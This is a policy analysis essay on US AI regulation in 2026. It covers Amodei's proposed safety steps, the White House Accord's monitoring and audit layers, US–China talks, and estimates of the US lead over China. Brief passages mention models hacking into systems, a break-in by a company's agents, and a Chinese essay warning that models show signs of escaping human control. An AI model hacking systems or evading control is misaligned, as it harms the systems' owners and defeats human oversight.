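1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
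2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. The second needs the government's help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei expressed the most doubt about the third, which he wanted only "to the extent this is possible".

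He also ranked the agreements world leaders might reach by feasibility, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

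Amodei argued that coordinated pacing could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Whether the country could slow down and keep its lead depends on the third step. If American developers slow down by a year and Chinese developers do not, any lead shorter than a year disappears. Earlier in 2026, Amodei himself had argued that authoritarian countries would simply keep going if democracies slowed, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop.

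The speed limit is his best answer to that problem. If both countries obeyed it, the leader would stay ahead, but neither could use AI-driven research to gain a permanent lead. A government whose goal is to stay ahead could accept those terms, but one that wants to reach AGI first because it expects a permanent advantage would have to give up that advantage. The limit would also make cheating more rewarding, since a country that secretly broke it could overtake a rival that complied. Verification therefore matters more here than for a ban on designing pathogens.

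In the remarks the Associated Press reported, Altman endorsed only part of the plan. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This was still a large change from May 2025, when he told Cruz's committee that he would accept regulation as long as it did not slow the companies down.

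The others gave more general support. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella "indicated agreement", according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. General support does not commit a company to a date, a limit on training or an outside inspector, so it should not be counted as support for all three steps.

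The statements did not mean that anyone had slowed down. The Associated Press pointed out that the companies could slow down at any time, but that competition between them had produced many of the advances. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI put off its sale while it worked on safety. Each had a good commercial reason to prefer that all the companies slow down together, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others. That preference is self-interested, but one would also expect it from executives who believed in the danger and did not trust their competitors.

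### Trump, Sacks and Johnson reply

Trump, David Sacks and Mike Johnson all answered within a couple of days. Trump and Johnson both invoked China, but Trump denied the danger while Johnson accepted that there was some. Sacks said little about either subject and attacked the companies' motives.

On 13 September, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said the government could add guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. The next day he called Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump told the audience.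 "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

These are separate arguments, and Trump did not need both. If the danger is a hoax, a safety rule prevents nothing and isn't worth even a small burden, whatever China does. Competition with China matters only if the danger is real, because a government then has to weigh that danger against the risk of falling behind. Trump never publicly weighed the two. His suggestion that winning reduces the risk would apply to a threat that came mainly from a hostile country's AI, but not to the Hugging Face incident, where the agents belonged to a leading American company.

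Johnson came closer to weighing the two. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but feared that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. On CNN he said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," as reported in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (Womack, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders did want a pause, but Amodei had explicitly said that he was not asking for a halt. Johnson's objection is strong against a moratorium, which would stop American progress while China continues, but it hardly applies to embedded evaluators, which might only slightly inconvenience a company. He proposed getting the executives and policymakers into a big room, probably at the White House, to "sort this out".

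Sacks, who by then co-chaired a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies to stop asking for help. He wrote that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that the companies faced heavy liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

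Sacks was right that no law stops Anthropic from delaying its own models. His argument was weaker for the companies acting together, because an agreement among competitors not to build a product is the kind antitrust law is meant to police. This is why Amodei wanted the government involved.

Sacks's reply also fits poorly with the race argument. If an American slowdown would give China a decisive victory, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Someone who believed this would have urged Anthropic to keep going. Sacks instead offered his support, which suggests that in these posts he objected more to government control over the industry than to the loss of a few months.

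Sacks and Trump also disagreed about what regulation would do to the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the companies wanted rules that would entrench them. The same rule can't both bankrupt a company and entrench it. Sacks's view is more plausible for rules that small companies would struggle to follow, but a rule that applies only to companies with the most capable models would not affect most start-ups.

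Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development, and noted that the chief executives had acknowledged the need. Neither he nor Johnson proposed concrete steps. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that people judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether flights arrive on time and without crashing. By that standard, a country with the most capable models and a record of break-ins would not clearly be leading.

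### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The meeting Johnson wanted took place on 29 September. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was Trump's new name for ordinary AI. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI (part of his company SpaceX), Huang of Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving a keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

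The text fits on one page, with a second for signatures. It states that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
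2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to the measures regardless.

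The accord creates no legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June made the president's anger a serious concern, but that pressure depends on one person and could disappear if his mood changed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

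The accord covers only part of the first step in Amodei's plan. It provides for outside evaluators, but a company could meet the terms by hiring an auditor who visits occasionally, which is much less than a team with badges and laptops. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI, and the signatories made no commitment about other countries. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and each company chooses and pays its auditor. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but the law sets standards for those auditors and regulators can punish bad ones.

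Even so, the accord is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement two weeks earlier that the danger was a hoax. He signed a document that treats biological and chemical weapons and uncontrolled hacking by models as risks that companies should monitor. The leadership goal seems to have affected how he responded to the risks more than whether he recognized them. He accepted safeguards that need not delay a release but left out the slower pace that several of the companies had asked for. The House bills on frontier models, by contrast, would put independent audits into law.

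The accord originally had no deadlines. In October, Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and by the middle of the month it had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Each company has until 31 December to form its internal safety team and hire an external auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

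There is still no penalty for missing a date. The order of the dates is also slightly odd, because the companies will hire auditors about a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls those auditors assess. This may not matter much if the auditors spend January getting familiar with the companies, but it would if companies used the gap to choose auditors whose methods they liked and then wrote the standards to match.

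### Trump and Xi on AI safety

The race argument rests on the assumption that China will not slow down. The United States could test this by asking China, and Trump had the chance to ask Xi Jinping, China's leader, at their three meetings between May and November 2026.

On 24 September, before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said he did not expect any new guardrails on AI. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he said that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of these remarks. But at the White House that day, Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported.

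The summit produced two modest agreements. The countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks the weekend before, and some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

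A channel like this can be useful even if neither country slows AI development. If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether the United States had ordered it. But having a telephone line doesn't show that either country would accept a limit on development. By 2 October, Trump was again rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

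The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, noted that his administration had just proposed new restrictions of its own. The Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Trump was therefore objecting to rules that bind American developers, not to government control of AI in general. He objected in particular to what he called "globalist regulation", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump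 and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

Later that day, in their private meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not include a reply from Trump on the subject.

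Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report cited in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Within a day, Trump had opposed "robust" regulation and supported "reasonable" regulation, without defining either. The two statements are compatible if he meant that he would accept light rules and refuse heavy ones. He may also have been saying what he thought each audience wanted to hear.

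The Chinese and American accounts agree that the leaders discussed safety, but neither contains a specific rule. Xi's call for human control, like Trump's statements, commits his country to nothing that anyone could check. China's domestic actions are better evidence of its intentions than Xi's summit statements. Still, Xi's repeated proposals to cooperate are awkward for a government that justifies its regulatory restraint by saying that China will never cooperate. That government could make a specific offer, such as mutual testing for biological risks, and see whether China accepts. The public record of the three meetings shows no such offer.

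The relationship was friendly enough for one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

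### Do voters accept the race argument?

Politicians who say the country cannot risk regulating AI are also claiming something about what voters will tolerate. Pollsters can test this claim only by asking people to choose between safety rules and speed, or between safety rules and beating China. Many polls about AI do not include such a question. In a July 2026 Fox News poll, for example, 70 per cent of registered voters opposed building AI data centres in their area and 30 per cent supported it. Someone could oppose a nearby data centre because of electricity bills and still want the United States to win the AI race.

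Gallup came closer with a spring 2025 survey of about 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the question presented the trade-off as slower development and did not mention China. Some of the 80 per cent might have answered differently if Gallup had told them that a rival would get ahead.

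In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked about 1,000 American voters to choose between two approaches to AI. One was a careful, controlled approach that prevented the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the country. The other was moving as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach.

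The question's wording favored caution, because it presented caution as protection from terrorists but left out what might happen if another country developed the technology first. Even so, the poll shows that Republicans do not automatically choose speed when a pollster mentions a contest between countries, and that national security can be an argument for caution as well as for haste.

Both surveys came before the incidents and warnings of 2026. By then, some Republican activists were rejecting the choice. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member, chairs Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against new data centres. She told Fox News Digital that she wanted guardrails that protect Americans "while allowing American innovation to lead the world". She believed the country could protect children, workers and national security and also keep China from winning. Barack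 Obama advised Democrats to campaign on a plan that addressed AI safety, children and lost jobs. The remarks that the Associated Press quoted did not mention China.

The industry spent heavily on the opposite message. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It promised to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Brockman and Amodei had thus backed opposing sides before they signed the same accord in September.

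In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. These results are weak evidence about the race argument. Candidates backed by pro-safety groups may have won because it was a good year for Democrats, and voters angry about data centres may not have thought about China. The election does show that more than $100 million and a warning about China were not enough to make opposition to regulation a winning cause.

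Transformer expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Asked in Shenzhen about working with the Democrats, Trump said he would not veto reasonable safeguards. According to News Made Clear, which credited the financial news service Newsquawk, he objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. That objection concerns the value of American companies, so he could oppose a rule on those grounds even if it did not reduce the country's lead over China.

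## Whether China is racing to AGI, and how far ahead the United States is

Two of the race argument's five premises are that China is close behind the United States and that it will not slow down if the United States does. People often support both by saying that China is racing to build AGI, but what China wants and how close it is are separate questions. A country could be three months behind without caring about AGI, or be determined to build AGI but lack the chips.

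### What Chinese policy asks for

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified in April 2026 at a House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve a wide range of industries and services, and that their goal is "not to achieve AGI".

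He cited two national programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. Both aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Chan said China was running several AI races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to put AI into physical machines. The latest five-year plan and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund both give priority to "embodied AI", which includes robots. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

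Most of this serves the adoption goal, both at home and abroad. China also has a leadership goal. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lehane probably had this target in mind when he told the White House that the Communist Party was determined to overtake America by that year. Like the American declarations, the target does not require AGI.

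Chan's evidence comes from published programmes, which would not reveal a secret one. He also attributes China's focus on cheap, useful models partly to necessity. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese companies also cannot get enough chips, and the government might change its priorities if they could.

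### AGI laboratories, state money and the Qiushi essay

Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective.

These statements show what the companies want, but like OpenAI's charter, they do not set a national objective. On the public record, the two countries look fairly similar, in that both governments want to lead in AI and have it widely used, and companies in both want AGI. But the Communist Party has more control over Chinese companies than the US government has over American ones, and could more easily take over an AGI project if it wanted one.

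The Chinese state also spends heavily on computing. Chan told the committee that China had a "Manhattan Project-like program". The U.S.-China Commission used the same comparison for its AGI proposal, but the Chinese programme is for making chips without foreign suppliers. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes another scheme, East Data, West Compute, which aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) A government would want all this whether it was preparing to build AGI or to put AI in every hospital, so the spending is weak evidence of which goal China has.

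Many American officials see a race anyway. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026. The chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not let China gain a technological edge, and Senator Jim Banks said the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power". Neither claim depends on China seeking AGI. Chan agrees that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, and a senator could reasonably worry about that alone.

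Some people in Beijing clearly take the prospect of AGI seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, said he had not seen such strong language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

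Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. They found experts in China as well as the United States who worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape control.

The essay is evidence against the view that China's leaders see AI only as a better tool for factories, or that they have given no thought to the danger. It is less clear what they would do about the danger. A party that believes in an intelligence explosion might want to prevent one or control it, and might also hope that the warning will persuade Americans to slow down. Like Xi's proposals to Trump, the essay places no duty on any Chinese laboratory.

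### Who is in the race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

The race that outsiders can observe is mainly among American companies, which keep overtaking one another. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. If this is the main race, Congress is in a much stronger position to regulate than opponents of regulation suggest, because one federal law could slow all the leading companies at once without any of them losing its place to another.

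Who first claimed that China is racing to AGI has little bearing on whether it is true, though, and the claim could become true because people believe it. In Chan's account of the chip industry, American restrictions on technology sales in 2022 and 2023 shocked Chinese officials into making self-sufficiency in chips a priority. If the American government announces a race to AGI and acts accordingly, it might similarly persuade China to enter it.

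In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, which is the premise that makes being first so valuable. But he disputes the claim that China is already trying to get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly holds that a race has not begun, though some people seem to believe it has.

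### Catching up without declaring a race

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a rival can catch up without declaring a race. A government that wants AI to do more and more of the work in laboratories, offices and ministries is seeking something close to AGI, whatever it calls the policy. Its companies will keep improving their models to win customers, and one company could reach AGI without instruction from Beijing.

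China also has many companies that might build AGI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Few people had heard of DeepSeek, for example, before its models alarmed American investors in early 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects China to be a formidable rival "if and when" the Communist Party mobilises for AGI, and the chips and data centres China is paying for now would help it to do so.

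So the argument against regulation can hold even if China isn't racing to AGI. It needs only the weaker claim that Chinese companies would keep advancing while American ones waited, which is probably true. But Chinese companies that are catching up partly by following American ones would have less to follow if the American companies slowed down, so Chinese progress might slow somewhat too. China's aims also affect what a negotiator could achieve, because a government that mainly wants better factories would give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced models than one that expects AGI to make it dominant.

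### The lead in months

In June 2026, Sacks warned that overregulation could erase a US lead of six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Dan Wang gave the same range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November.

Analysts usually estimate how far China trails the United States by scoring many models on the same tests, taking the best Chinese score, and finding when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models on 3 December. The best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

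When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, the same method gave a lag of 64 days. Neither model changed in the 29 days between the two estimates. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, when it drops. A politician can therefore honestly report a lead of either two or three months, depending on the date.

The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lead is also hard to measure because companies release models in jumps, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Counting from the next American model above that score understates the lead, and counting from the one below overstates it. Raschka counts from the first American model that equals or beats the Chinese score, so his figures probably understate the lead. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend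 lines to both countries' models and measure the distance between them.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, drew trend lines of this kind when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed its method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

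p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results. It reported them on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, though it was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were nearly level on competition mathematics, but on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and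 DeepSeek V4 scored 44.

The gap can be even wider in hacking, the ability that worried Washington most in 2026, and an overall lead in months does not show this. When British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

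Percentages often make the countries look closer than months do. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. If one model answers 96 per cent of questions correctly and another 93 per cent, they are three points apart, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of tests to compare models from different years, because every test is a product of its era.

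Extending a trend line can mislead too. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open-weight models would match closed ones on that date. He doubted the result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed at just under five months for two years. On 3 December, Raschka's comparison, which used a different index from the same testing firm, still showed the best open-weight model three months behind.

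Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and nine months, so Sacks's range was reasonable, though towards the upper end. His range may also have become more accurate since he gave it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

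All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and by late 2026 they were sometimes holding models back for safety work, so the American lead could be longer than these comparisons show. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

The same number of months can also represent very different gaps in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to two months, the same 4.4-month lead would let them handle tasks 4.6 times as long. If AI progress is speeding up, as Amodei believes, the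 gap in what the models can do will grow even if the lead in months stays constant.

### The lead in computing capacity

The American lead looks much larger when measured in chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

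Huawei does not publish a count of the chips at Horinger, so the researchers worked it out from satellite images:

1. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower.
3. From Huawei's chip sales, and assuming a four-month delay between sale and use, they estimated which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.
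4. They converted these into "H100-equivalents", using a well-known Nvidia chip as the unit. One Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100.

The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

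ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed by that of an H100. The result is rough because chips rarely run at peak speed, and training a large model also depends on memory and on how quickly thousands of chips can exchange data. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking many of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

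Comparing one pair of buildings also doesn't show how the two countries compare overall. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap in chip production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

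Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a survey of sites inside China would miss. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that these companies would have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and close to that of Colossus 2. The restrictions the Commerce Department proposed in November were aimed at this kind of access.

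Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its computing capacity, more than its lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the work of AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments. This is plausible, but the American chips belong to companies that compete with one another. If five companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much computing capacity as China would if it pooled all its chips. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the chips, which suggests that the American advantage has so far produced a smaller lead than its size implies.

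### The lead in adoption

Which country leads in adoption depends on the measure. American companies earn far more from their models, but Chan testified that people had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, and that developers had built more new models on top of the Chinese ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast and cheap.

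Download counts leave out most of the American industry, because nobody can download a closed model such as Claude. They also count a student's experiment and a bank's whole customer service system as one download each. Revenue, by contrast, understates the use of open models, since a company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, it found that they trailed American models in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

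Price explains part of that rise. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven tests. This result supports the House Homeland Security Committee's warning about cheap Chinese models.

### Why a lead of months may not last

A lead in AI is partly a lead in knowledge, which is hard to keep from spreading. When researchers publish a better way to train a model, competitors in either country can use it within weeks. Chan pointed out that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations, which American researchers recognise, and that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. American companies have been publishing less of their best work, which slows the spread, but employees still take what they know with them when they change jobs.

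Open-weight models spread even faster, because anyone can download and modify them. At present this helps American developers at least as much as Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese laboratories therefore have little to gain from American open-weight models, while many Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese ones.

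Developers can also draw on closed models through distillation, which means asking a strong model many questions and using the answers to train a weaker one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns run through networks of accounts. Chan thinks this is serious but explains only part of China's progress, since distillation can improve a model only so far. A laboratory can use it to get close to the best American model, but will need other methods to overtake it.

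Stealing a model's weights could close the gap in capability at once. The weights are a file, and someone who copied it would have the model without the years of research and months of training. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, so the lead in computing would remain. The victim could also train a better model, although the thief would know much more about how to match it.

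Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drew on press reports to explain how Chinese companies had stayed close behind American ones for two years by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips outside China and training on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories acted against all three practices, and Parekh expected the American lead, then three to six months, to grow to nine. If Parekh is right, the size of the lead depends heavily on how well the United States protects its chips and models, as well as on how fast its companies work.

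### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, politicians and some intelligence analysts warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used better satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration expanded the American missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union later built up its own.

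Kuiken's advice to assume that China is further along than it appears would also have sounded sensible in 1958, when American officials wrongly believed that their country was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. An important difference is that those officials could not inspect a Soviet missile, whereas anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. The test results support current officials' view that the United States is ahead.

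The uncertainty has also shifted from capabilities to intentions. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union wanted long-range missiles, but the United States misjudged how many it had. With AI, outsiders can measure China's public models fairly well and roughly estimate its chips, but they know much less about whether its leaders want AGI. Satellite images settled the argument over missiles. Analysts can use them to count the cooling towers at Horinger, but not to learn what the Communist Party plans to do with the computers there.

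## What regulation costs the lead, compared with chips and security

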